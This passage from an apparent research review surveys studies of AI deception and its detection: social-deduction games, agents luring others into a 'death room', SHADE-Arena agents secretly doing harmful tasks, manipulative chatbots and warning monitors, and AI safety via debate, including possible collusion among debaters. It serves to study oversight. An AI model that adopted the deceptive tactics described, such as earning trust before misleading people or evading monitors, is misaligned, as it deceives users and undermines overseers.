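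The main evidence comes from *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which adapts the video game of the same name. Two impostors try to kill five crewmates, who complete tasks around a map and hold meetings to vote out suspects. The researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models and gave each model separate Elo ratings for deception and detection. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering, were much better than the rest at deceiving but no better than smaller and older models at detecting deception.

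This seems to contradict the Mafia result, possibly because the two studies set up their teams differently. In the Mafia games, one model played all five villagers, so a better detector improved the whole team. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso filled all seven places at random from the 18 models. A crewmate that correctly identified an impostor could still lose if weaker teammates outvoted it, while an impostor had only one teammate. This would make the models' detection ratings differ less than their actual detection skill.

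Crewmates can also win without detecting anyone, by finishing their tasks. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 192 matches between copies of the same model in a 3D version of the game. The crewmates won 105 of them, but only seven of those wins came from voting out the impostors. Crewmates' win rate can therefore depend much more on completing tasks efficiently than on spotting liars.

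The choice of models may also matter, since none of the 14 in the Mafia games was a reasoning model. General ability may help detection more than deception, while training in reasoning may do the reverse. A smaller comparison by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso doesn't fit that explanation. In 400 games between two non-reasoning models, the larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, did better as an impostor, and the smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. But with only two models, this could reflect their particular strengths rather than a trend. The Mafia experiment is a better test of how detection changes with ability, because its teams were uniform and its villagers could win only by finding the deceiver.

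Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also trained a probe on unrelated examples of honest and dishonest statements. The probe used a model's internal activity during the games to separate deceptive actions from others, with an AUROC of 0.99, far better than the players managed. However, the researchers acknowledge that it may have been detecting the model's impostor role, which its instructions stated, rather than the deception itself.

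### What decides who wins

A detector's success also depends on how well the honest players make their case. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* measured this with a version of Mafia that comes down to one conversation. A detective knows who the mafioso is, the mafioso denies it, and a villager must decide which of them to believe. If *p* is the mafioso's chance of winning, the researchers found that a simple formula predicts the results well:

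ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and *v* is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between *m* and *d*. If *v* is zero or *m* equals *d*, the villager does no better than chance.

Ten models played 14,000 of these games, and the larger ones were not consistently better at detecting. Grok 3 Mini, a small model, voted correctly 85.7% of the time as the villager, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. Some honest players also wasted their advantage. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did not reveal its role in 69.9% of its games as the detective. Detectives did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last, even though speaking order has nothing to do with the strength of their evidence.

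Game results may also depend less on deception than they appear to. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of *Among Us* in which Llama 3.2 played every role. A second model classified 91% of the deceptive statements as equivocation (vague or noncommittal remarks) and only 2% as outright falsehoods. Deceptive statements became more common as players ejected more suspects, but the number of deceptive statements of any type did not predict which side won. The number of impostors mattered far more. Since the study used only one family of models, it can't show whether more capable models would gain more from deceiving.

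Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, tried to measure detection by statement rather than by wins. Two werewolves played against six honest players. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the listeners judged whether it was. The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the honest players won 10, and 20 had no winner. The listeners' judgments were 52% accurate overall. Listeners were more suspicious of the doctor, an honest player who can protect others, than of the werewolves.

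Doubtful labels weaken what looks like strong evidence that models are poor detectors. The ordinary villagers marked 107 of their own 150 statements as deceptive, apparently because they counted hedging and caution as deception. The paper is also inconsistent about its data. Its abstract reports 7,320 statements and a deception rate of 31% for werewolves, while its results section covers 324 statements and implies a rate of 76%. Agarwal and colleagues started from the hypothesis that deception scales faster than detection, but their pooled results can't test it because they don't show how performance changes as models scale.

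### Willingness to deceive

A model told to play a werewolf has to deceive to win, so its results show little about whether it would choose to deceive. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) studied that choice with a game that assigns no deceptive role. Four AI agents must each pick one of four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room" that costs points. One agent knows which room is dangerous and can warn the others, keep quiet or steer someone into it.

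Eight frontier models each played the informed agent 49 times. The researchers classified 6% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs as deceptive, the lowest share, and 100% of the runs by Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Among models from the same developer, the more capable ones were not less deceptive. The researchers counted silence as deception, which narrower definitions would not, and Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or went along with a harmful plan. The two Claude models usually went further and proposed the dangerous room to another agent. An outright false statement was the main form of deception in only one of the 392 runs.

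These rates measure models' willingness to play a deceptive role, not their skill at it, so they can't show whether deception is outpacing detection. They do suggest that a model's win rate in other games may partly reflect that willingness.

*Four Bridges* also found false positives, in which agents doubted a truthful warning. Win rates tend to hide these errors. When the informed agent behaved honestly, about half of the agents it warned openly questioned the warning, and Claude Opus 5 did so 84% of the time. Of the agents that expressed doubt, 44% went on to enter the death room, compared with 21% of those that didn't.

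In another version of the game, the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew which room was dangerous, without naming it. Six of the eight models then became much less deceptive. Honest warnings also worked far better. The share of honest runs in which at least one agent entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%. Casey and colleagues think the other agents pressed the informed one to identify itself, so it had to either tell the truth or lie directly.

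### Results with newer models

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have repeated the slope comparison with current models. The closest is a tournament by Ahn and colleagues in which 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 1,152 matches. Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates (correlation 0.71). In *Among Them* (2025), which tested older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku was the best impostor and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best crewmate. The newer result suggests that the two skills may be more closely related than *Among Them* implied.

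However, Ahn and colleagues did not plot either win rate against general ability, so their tournament doesn't show how quickly each rises with it. The wins also reflect more than conversation. The biggest difference between the strongest and weakest impostors was that the strongest pretended to do tasks 6.6 times as often. *SocialGym* (2026) found that hidden-role games alone ranked ten models in the same order as its full set of games, which suggests these games largely measure general ability.

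Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run a public Werewolf leaderboard on which models play both sides. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes the leaderboard as showing one combined rating for each model. Separate ratings for werewolves and villagers would let researchers track how fast deception and detection each improve as developers release new models.

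Training models for a particular game could also change the balance between deceiver and detector, but the results are mixed. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that rewarding models for winning did not reliably make them better at such games overall. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, trained crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games against impostors trained specifically to beat them. A detector can therefore keep up with a deceiver that adapts to it, at least in a small game that both sides can practise repeatedly.

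### What games leave out

Players in Mafia know that someone is lying, and usually how many liars there are. With one mafia member among six players, the base rate of liars is about 17%. People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely expect to be deceived, and a far smaller share of the messages they read may be manipulative. The two versions of *Four Bridges* show how much players' expectations can matter. Games probably overstate how often a detector would notice deception it had no reason to look for.

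These contests may understate what a detector could do with outside evidence. A villager can't consult a reliable record of what happened during the night, whereas a person or model judging a political claim can often look for its source. The deceiver is also more restricted than a persuasive chatbot. Replying faster seems to have been a large part of how AI beat human debaters, but a deceiver in the Mafia games couldn't gain that advantage because each surviving player spoke once per round. Most of the lies concern who did what in a fictional setting, so they don't test whether a judge can recognise an invented statistic or a selective summary of real research.

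Most of these studies also leave out people. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compare people and models indirectly in *Hidden in Plain Text*. They gave transcripts of Mafia games to an automatic detector, which identified the mafia less accurately in 35 games played by GPT-4o than in 28 played by humans. GPT-4o may have been better at hiding as mafia, or it may have asked fewer revealing questions as a villager. To separate these explanations, researchers would need people and models to play both roles in the same games.

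## Whether an AI assistant helps people catch deception

People who talk to a persuasive chatbot could have a second AI check what it tells them. This could help if people and models make different mistakes and can correct each other. For example, a person might notice that an adviser keeps asking for personal details, while a model might notice that a link leads to the wrong website. Researchers call it human-AI complementarity when the two together do better than either alone. However, people may adopt the assistant's errors along with its correct answers.

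### What a person has to add

Some simple arithmetic shows why complementarity is hard to achieve. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message is deceptive, and is right with probability *a*. A person sees each answer and can overrule it. The person overrules a share *c* of the AI's wrong answers, which corrects them, and a share *s* of its right answers, which spoils them. Together they achieve:

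accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *s*

The person improves on the AI only if *c* / *s* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *c* is the share of its wrong answers that the person overrules, and *s* is the share of its right answers that the person overrules. The person must therefore be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one if the AI is right 80% of the time, and more than nine times as likely if it is right 90% of the time. Someone who overrules 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would raise accuracy from 80% to 84% with the first AI, but lower it from 90% to 87% with the second.

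The base-rate problem applies here too, because the AI's mistakes are the rare event. As the assistant improves, a person whose judgment stays the same contributes less and eventually makes its answers worse.

### Combining separate judgments

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. They used 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. More than 420 people took part, with three to five answering each question. GPT-5-mini, a small model, answered each question 20 times. For each question, the researchers took the most common human answer and the model's most common answer.

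The researchers dropped one dataset on which the AI was almost perfect. They used some of the remaining questions to set rules for combining the AI and human answers, then tested the rules on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of these and the people on 49.9%. The best rules, which used the human answer only when the AI was relatively unsure, reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from no gain. Even a perfect rule could not have added much more than nine points, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

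People were more competitive at detecting deception. They read transcripts of an AI assistant and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, a friendly tutor may be trying to get the user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, an assistant may be defending a false answer to a factual question. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does an office task and may also be secretly carrying out a harmful one. The last column of the table is calculated from the share of deceptive transcripts in each full dataset.

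| Transcripts | People (majority vote) | GPT-5-mini | Calling every transcript suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% | about 64% |
| Web of Lies | 73.3% | 81.7% | about 67% |
| SHADE-Arena | 42.2% | 57.8% | about 67% |

People led the AI by one transcript out of 60 on Hidden Agenda. On SHADE-Arena, both would have scored higher by suspecting every agent. Both Hidden Agenda scores may also be too high, because a different model wrote most of each honest transcript, and a change in style could have made some of them recognisable. Still, in the deceptive transcripts from Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies, the deception had worked on the original user, and readers whose only task was to look for suspicious behaviour caught much of what those users had missed.

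People and the AI also made different mistakes. On Hidden Agenda, people caught attempts to coax information such as a researcher's email address out of the user, while the AI caught dangerous links. On SHADE-Arena, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, and the AI detected when a routine step, such as a payment, didn't match the instructions. The two disagreed on about 60% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts, so a rule that reliably picked the correct side could have raised accuracy considerably.

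Xu and colleagues' rule relied on confidence instead. On the deception tasks, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Its confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, compared with 0.81 on a sample of hard questions from all the datasets. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, since they contain no information about which answers are wrong. The researchers suggest sending each case to a person or the AI according to the type of threat, but haven't tested this.

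A stronger model would probably beat these volunteers by more, leaving them less to add. Its confidence might also be a better guide to when it was wrong, which would make its answers easier to combine with the volunteers' answers. Results for one small model can't show which effect would be larger.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared the usual approach, in which people see the AI's advice and can revise their own judgments, with one that keeps the two judgments separate. When the person and the AI disagreed, a human tie-breaker made an independent decision. This was more accurate than letting people revise their judgments, which suggests keeping the two separate until someone combines them.

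### Showing people the AI's answer

Most assistants show people their answers. Xu and colleagues tested whether this helps, using 122 questions about which GPT-5-mini had been relatively unsure. A new group of participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the AI's answer was right, showing it raised human accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The wrong suggestions did no measurable harm on average, probably because most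 people would have got those questions wrong anyway.

Only 17 of the 122 questions were about deception. On those, AI help raised human accuracy from about 51% to 69%, but the AI alone got 14 of the 17 right (82%). When people gained by following the AI, the assistant in the transcript was deceptive, and the AI's suspicion made them reconsider behaviour they would have dismissed. This is useful if people tend to be too trusting, but 17 transcripts are too few to show how often a false accusation would also persuade them.

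The researchers also tried splitting each question into parts. GPT-5-mini answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model assembled a final answer. This raised accuracy on some factual and reading questions, but every final answer on the 17 deception transcripts was wrong. The model split up the topic of the conversation and left out the question about the assistant. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model produced ten subtasks on topics like weeds and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. Better instructions might fix this, but it shows how an assistant can direct people's attention away from the deception.

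People can also trust an assistant too little. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested how well people detect deception with advice from either a good or a poor AI lie detector. Those with the good detector reached an AUROC of 0.76, well below the detector's own 0.90. As the title indicates, they wrongly rejected some of its confident accusations. Those with the poor detector reached 0.57, compared with its own 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. People's performance therefore depended mainly on which detector they had, and neither group clearly improved on its detector.

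### Explanations and fact-checks

Earlier research found that fluent explanations can make an assistant's errors more convincing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), Si and colleagues found that people who checked claims with a model's explanations were faster than those who used search results and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced this reliance. Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*, studied explanations that were misleading by design and found that they changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

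In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) tested how AI fact-checks affect people's judgment of news headlines. The model identified most false headlines correctly, but its fact-checks did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People became less likely to believe true headlines that the model had wrongly labelled false, and more likely to believe false headlines when the model said it was unsure.

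### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

People might learn to ignore a bad assistant after using it for a while. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 tricky two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Participants answered them all and then discussed five with an adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much influence it still had.

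In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. An adviser that had been right four times persuaded 95% of the people who disagreed with it on the fifth question, while one that had been wrong four times persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, participants didn't learn the correct answers, and the two figures were 90% and 89%. People had been least sure about these questions, which made them easy to persuade.

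In the third experiment, a harder test, the fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of people who gave up their correct answer.

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
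| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, people became warier of the bad adviser. But those who had learned that their adviser was reliable were the easiest to mislead, and it talked two-thirds of them out of something they knew. Learning whom to trust hadn't helped them judge whether a particular argument was sound. A deceptive AI could exploit this by giving good advice until something important was at stake.

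Participants' existing knowledge gave them some protection. In Jones and colleagues' pooled experiments, AI advisers were more successful when arguing for true answers than for false ones. The difference was about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50% confident in their original answer, and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. People usually consult an assistant about things they don't know, so they will often lack this protection.

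The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65%. Human advisers who disagreed with a participant on the final question persuaded that person 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The human advisers seemed to struggle more to defend false answers, but the experiment was too small to show that the gap in persuasion rates between true and false answers differed between humans and AI.

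People who knew that an adviser was unreliable could not tell whether it was making honest mistakes or deceiving them. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 5.7 out of 7 for making honest mistakes and 5.9 for following instructions to mislead them.

The conversations were short and about puzzles, and in the first three experiments the participants were psychology students. People who use an assistant for months may get to know it better. But outside an experiment, feedback is usually slower and less clear. Someone who takes career advice from a chatbot may not find out for years whether it was good, and may never find out whether a political claim it made was true.

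### Warnings during a conversation

Another approach is to have a second AI watch the conversation and warn the user when something looks manipulative. In *AI Watchdog*, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative techniques at ten set points across 28 replies. Some participants saw an animated dog beside the chat. When a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, detected manipulation, the dog barked, named the technique and prompted the user to reconsider the message.

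Without warnings, people followed the manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time. Warnings that they could dismiss lowered this to 53.7%. One suggestion was a hotel that had lower ratings and cost more than the alternative, and the share of people choosing it fell from 50% to 13%. When people had to reply to each warning in writing before continuing, they followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which was not significantly different from the rate without warnings. Nor were the rates of about 60% among people briefed on the manipulation techniques beforehand. With 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate benefits.

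The warnings did not make people measurably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten, and the share of manipulative messages flagged did not differ significantly between groups. Participants who had the warning dog may have seen no reason to flag a message it had already barked at. But when asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been, they also gave no higher ratings than those without it.

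The assistant warned too often. In the group that could dismiss its warnings, it missed about 1.3 of the ten manipulative replies (a true positive rate of 87%) and flagged about 4.1 of the other 18 (a false positive rate of 23%). About two-thirds of its warnings were right, but only because more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If only 1% of replies were manipulative, about 4% of its warnings would be right, and most people would presumably turn it off.

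The largest test of live warnings avoided the problem of false alarms by giving the warning system inside information. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM, which showed a notice after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies, and users could open a tag to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the aim behind it.

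On a 100-point scale, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with it moved 3.3 points. This is a large reduction, but DISARM took its labels from private plans in which the chatbot had to state its tactic and aim before each reply. Someone talking to a stranger's chatbot would not have access to those plans. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels barely agreed with those of two human raters (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11). The human raters agreed only modestly with each other (0.35 to 0.49).

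The tags may not explain the whole effect, either. Orchinik and Rand's short general warning halved political persuasion without identifying any tactics, and DISARM began with a similar notice. No group in the DISARM experiment saw only the notice, so the results don't show how much the detailed tags added.

Like the earlier tests of warnings about political persuasion, the experiment included no honest chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether DISARM helped people tell good advice from bad. People who saw the warnings judged the chatbot and its advice less favourably on all ten measures, including how capable it was. They may have been judging it soundly, or they may have lost trust in it generally. In *AI Watchdog*, some of the participants' choices followed ordinary replies, but the results don't show whether false alarms led people to reject good suggestions.

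### Relying on the assistant or checking for oneself

An AI assistant is most likely to improve people's own judgment when it gives them something they can easily check. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions were most useful when they made checking easier, such as by giving readers of a long story a specific idea to look for. When checking was tedious, people tended to use the suggestion as a shortcut. *AI Watchdog* cites earlier experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

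For persuasion, this favours assistants that find evidence over those that only give a verdict. If a chatbot cites only the favourable studies of a policy, an assistant could link to the others, so the user could see what was missing without having to trust the assistant. None of these experiments tested such an assistant against a persuasive AI. People might not use it much, since DISARM users asked for sources or proof in only 1.1% of their messages, even though they had been told that the chatbot was manipulating them.

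Verdicts, confident explanations and warning labels mostly help only if people trust a second AI more than the first. That trust can be worthwhile, because unaided people are barely better than chance at spotting lies, and someone who defers to an accurate lie detector will probably catch more of them. Assisted people could then keep getting better at detection as the assistants improve. But their accuracy would depend on the assistant's, and without feedback they would be unlikely to notice if the assistant became unreliable or if a persuader learned to fool it.

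The assistant's operator may also have its own interests. *AI Watchdog* points out that a monitor that comments on another system's messages while someone reads them is a second layer of persuasion. The monitor's warnings changed what people chose without making them measurably more aware of manipulation, and a company could use the same method to steer customers away from a competitor's honest advice. The paper therefore recommends auditing such monitors independently, and running them on the user's own device so that they don't collect data on who is easiest to persuade.

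## Whether debate between AIs favours the truth

An AI assistant can protect someone from a persuasive AI only if the assistant is trustworthy. Debate is meant to remove the need for that trust by giving two opposing AIs a reason to expose each other's mistakes to a judge.

### The original proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The game has five steps:

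1. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, people can ask the model a question and skip the debate. The debates are there to make dishonest answers a losing strategy.

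In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of disagreement, without comparing beaches or prices, until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess. If both debaters always make their best move, the result of that line shows how the whole tree of possible arguments would turn out.

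The debate proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim that could be true in some settings and false in others.

"AI safety via debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that had learned to recognise a digit from six of its pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. An honest AI and a dishonest one then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, each arguing for a different digit. The honest AI won 88.9% of these debates, but only 74.4% when the dishonest AI did not have to commit to one wrong digit at the start. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them, so the experiment did not test debates in which an AI invents evidence.

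### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues also showed how much a limited judge could achieve in theory. They replaced the human with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions it can settle depend on what the AIs show it:

| What the judge sees | When the answer is "yes" | Complexity class |
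|---|---|---|
| The question alone | The judge says yes | P |
| Evidence from one AI | Some evidence makes the judge say yes | NP |
| Evidence and one reply | Some evidence makes the judge say yes whatever the reply | Σ₂P |
| A number of rounds that can grow with the question | Alice has a winning move for every move by Bob | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, the class of problems that a judge can handle with one adviser.

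Counting primes shows how debate achieves this. There are 78,498 primes below one million. If Alice says there are 78,499, Bob asks her how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is false, and Bob points to it. They then split that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime.

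The proof assumes optimal play, so in this example Bob must always know which half contains the lie. More generally, each debater must find a winning reply whenever one exists, even among an astronomical number of possibilities. The judge must also be right about the final statement. A human judge who firmly believes something false might reject the correct answer, which Irving and colleagues list among their main worries.

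Debaters must also compete, but Engels and colleagues point out that advanced AIs might instead collaborate to deceive the judge. Finally, training has to find the optimal strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude from the PSPACE result that people could supervise models that solve such problems, and argues that research on oversight should focus on what models can learn.

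Later theory relaxed the assumption about computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates that an honest AI can win with limited computation, even against an opponent with much more. However, an honest AI may reach the answer through a short calculation that would be impossibly long if written out for people to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debaters must then explore only part of the longer version, which creates a problem discussed below.

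### Why better persuaders need not hurt debate

Greater persuasive skill makes a lone dishonest adviser more dangerous. In a debate, the honest side gets more skilful too, so the result depends on which side the extra skill helps more. A simple invented model makes this concrete:

chance that the honest debater wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × *g*))

Here *s* is the skill of both debaters and *g* is the advantage that truth gives per unit of skill.

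| Skill of both debaters | Truth easier to argue (*g* = 0.5) | No difference (*g* = 0) | Lies easier to argue (*g* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 88% | 50% | 12% |

More persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate if truth has even a small advantage in the debate, and less accurate if lies have the advantage. Measuring how persuasive the debaters are therefore can't show whether debate works.

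The arithmetic is different for a single adviser. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer that the researchers have assigned, and that answer is wrong half the time. With two possible answers:

judge's accuracy = 50% + (*r* − *w*) / 2

Here *r* is how often the judge follows an adviser arguing for the right answer, and *w* is how often the judge follows one arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who follows the adviser 90% of the time in both cases is right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A more skilled adviser helps the judge only if the added skill raises *r* more than *w*.

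*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI models were more persuasive when defending positions that matched their prior beliefs, both in debates and as lone advisers. Yet in direct comparisons, arguments that went against the model's beliefs were rated higher for quality, especially clarity and relevance. A model's beliefs can also be wrong, so its greater persuasiveness when defending them is at best indirect evidence that truth has an advantage.

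### Early experiments with hidden texts

Until recently, AI models knew less than people about most subjects, so researchers gave the debaters an artificial advantage. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

Michael and colleagues tested debates between humans in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not show the same benefit.

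Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge preferred, judges became more accurate. This was the first good evidence that persuasive skill could help the honest side more. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, a more persuasive adviser made them less accurate. However, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, notes that the AI judge believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, so the comparison may reflect an unusually gullible judge.

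*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters to win instead of just selecting their best arguments. Training raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade the same judge brought no such gain.

Access to the story explains part of these results. A debater can quote a decisive passage that the judge could not otherwise see, and debate helps less when judges can read the story themselves. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Google DeepMind, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge saw everything but was a weaker model. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with an adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. But without hidden information, debate did not consistently make them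 more accurate than answering alone, and stronger debaters improved accuracy only modestly.

### Human judges and current debaters

Two recent experiments tested debate on people who already had beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they talked with a single adviser.

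Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger model and less familiar topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers spread 507 human judges over five conditions and recruited roughly equal numbers who began with a true or a false general belief about the topic.

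| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote among several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but scores started below chance. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged in the debate condition, and with so few, a score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started 10 points behind the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which could be due to chance.

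Debate therefore seems to correct some mistaken beliefs, but individual judges are still wrong too often to rely on. Voting helps, probably because different people make different mistakes. Discussion among the judges did not help, but their confidence was more informative. Among judges who had read a debate, including those who then discussed it, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for those who were at least 85% confident. Only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident, so a developer using them would have to set aside the rest.

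The single adviser in this experiment argues for the false answer half the time, so it resembles a model that may be deceptive, not one that is usually honest. If an adviser chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, a judge who always accepts its answer will also be right 90% of the time, far more often than the judges in these debates. Debate is more useful when developers don't know whether they can trust the adviser.

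Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates, with mixed results. When the researchers gave the models no prior belief, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the small Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate had more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to fix.

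Falsehoods also had an advantage in AI panels made up of copies of one model, where a minority judge who was right gave in to the majority more often than one who was wrong. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models.

### When an AI critic helps an AI judge

Debaters in most of these experiments had to defend an assigned answer, which isn't how Irving and colleagues designed the game. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the AIs choose their positions. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

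The table shows the gain in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in the cases it got right.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
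| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

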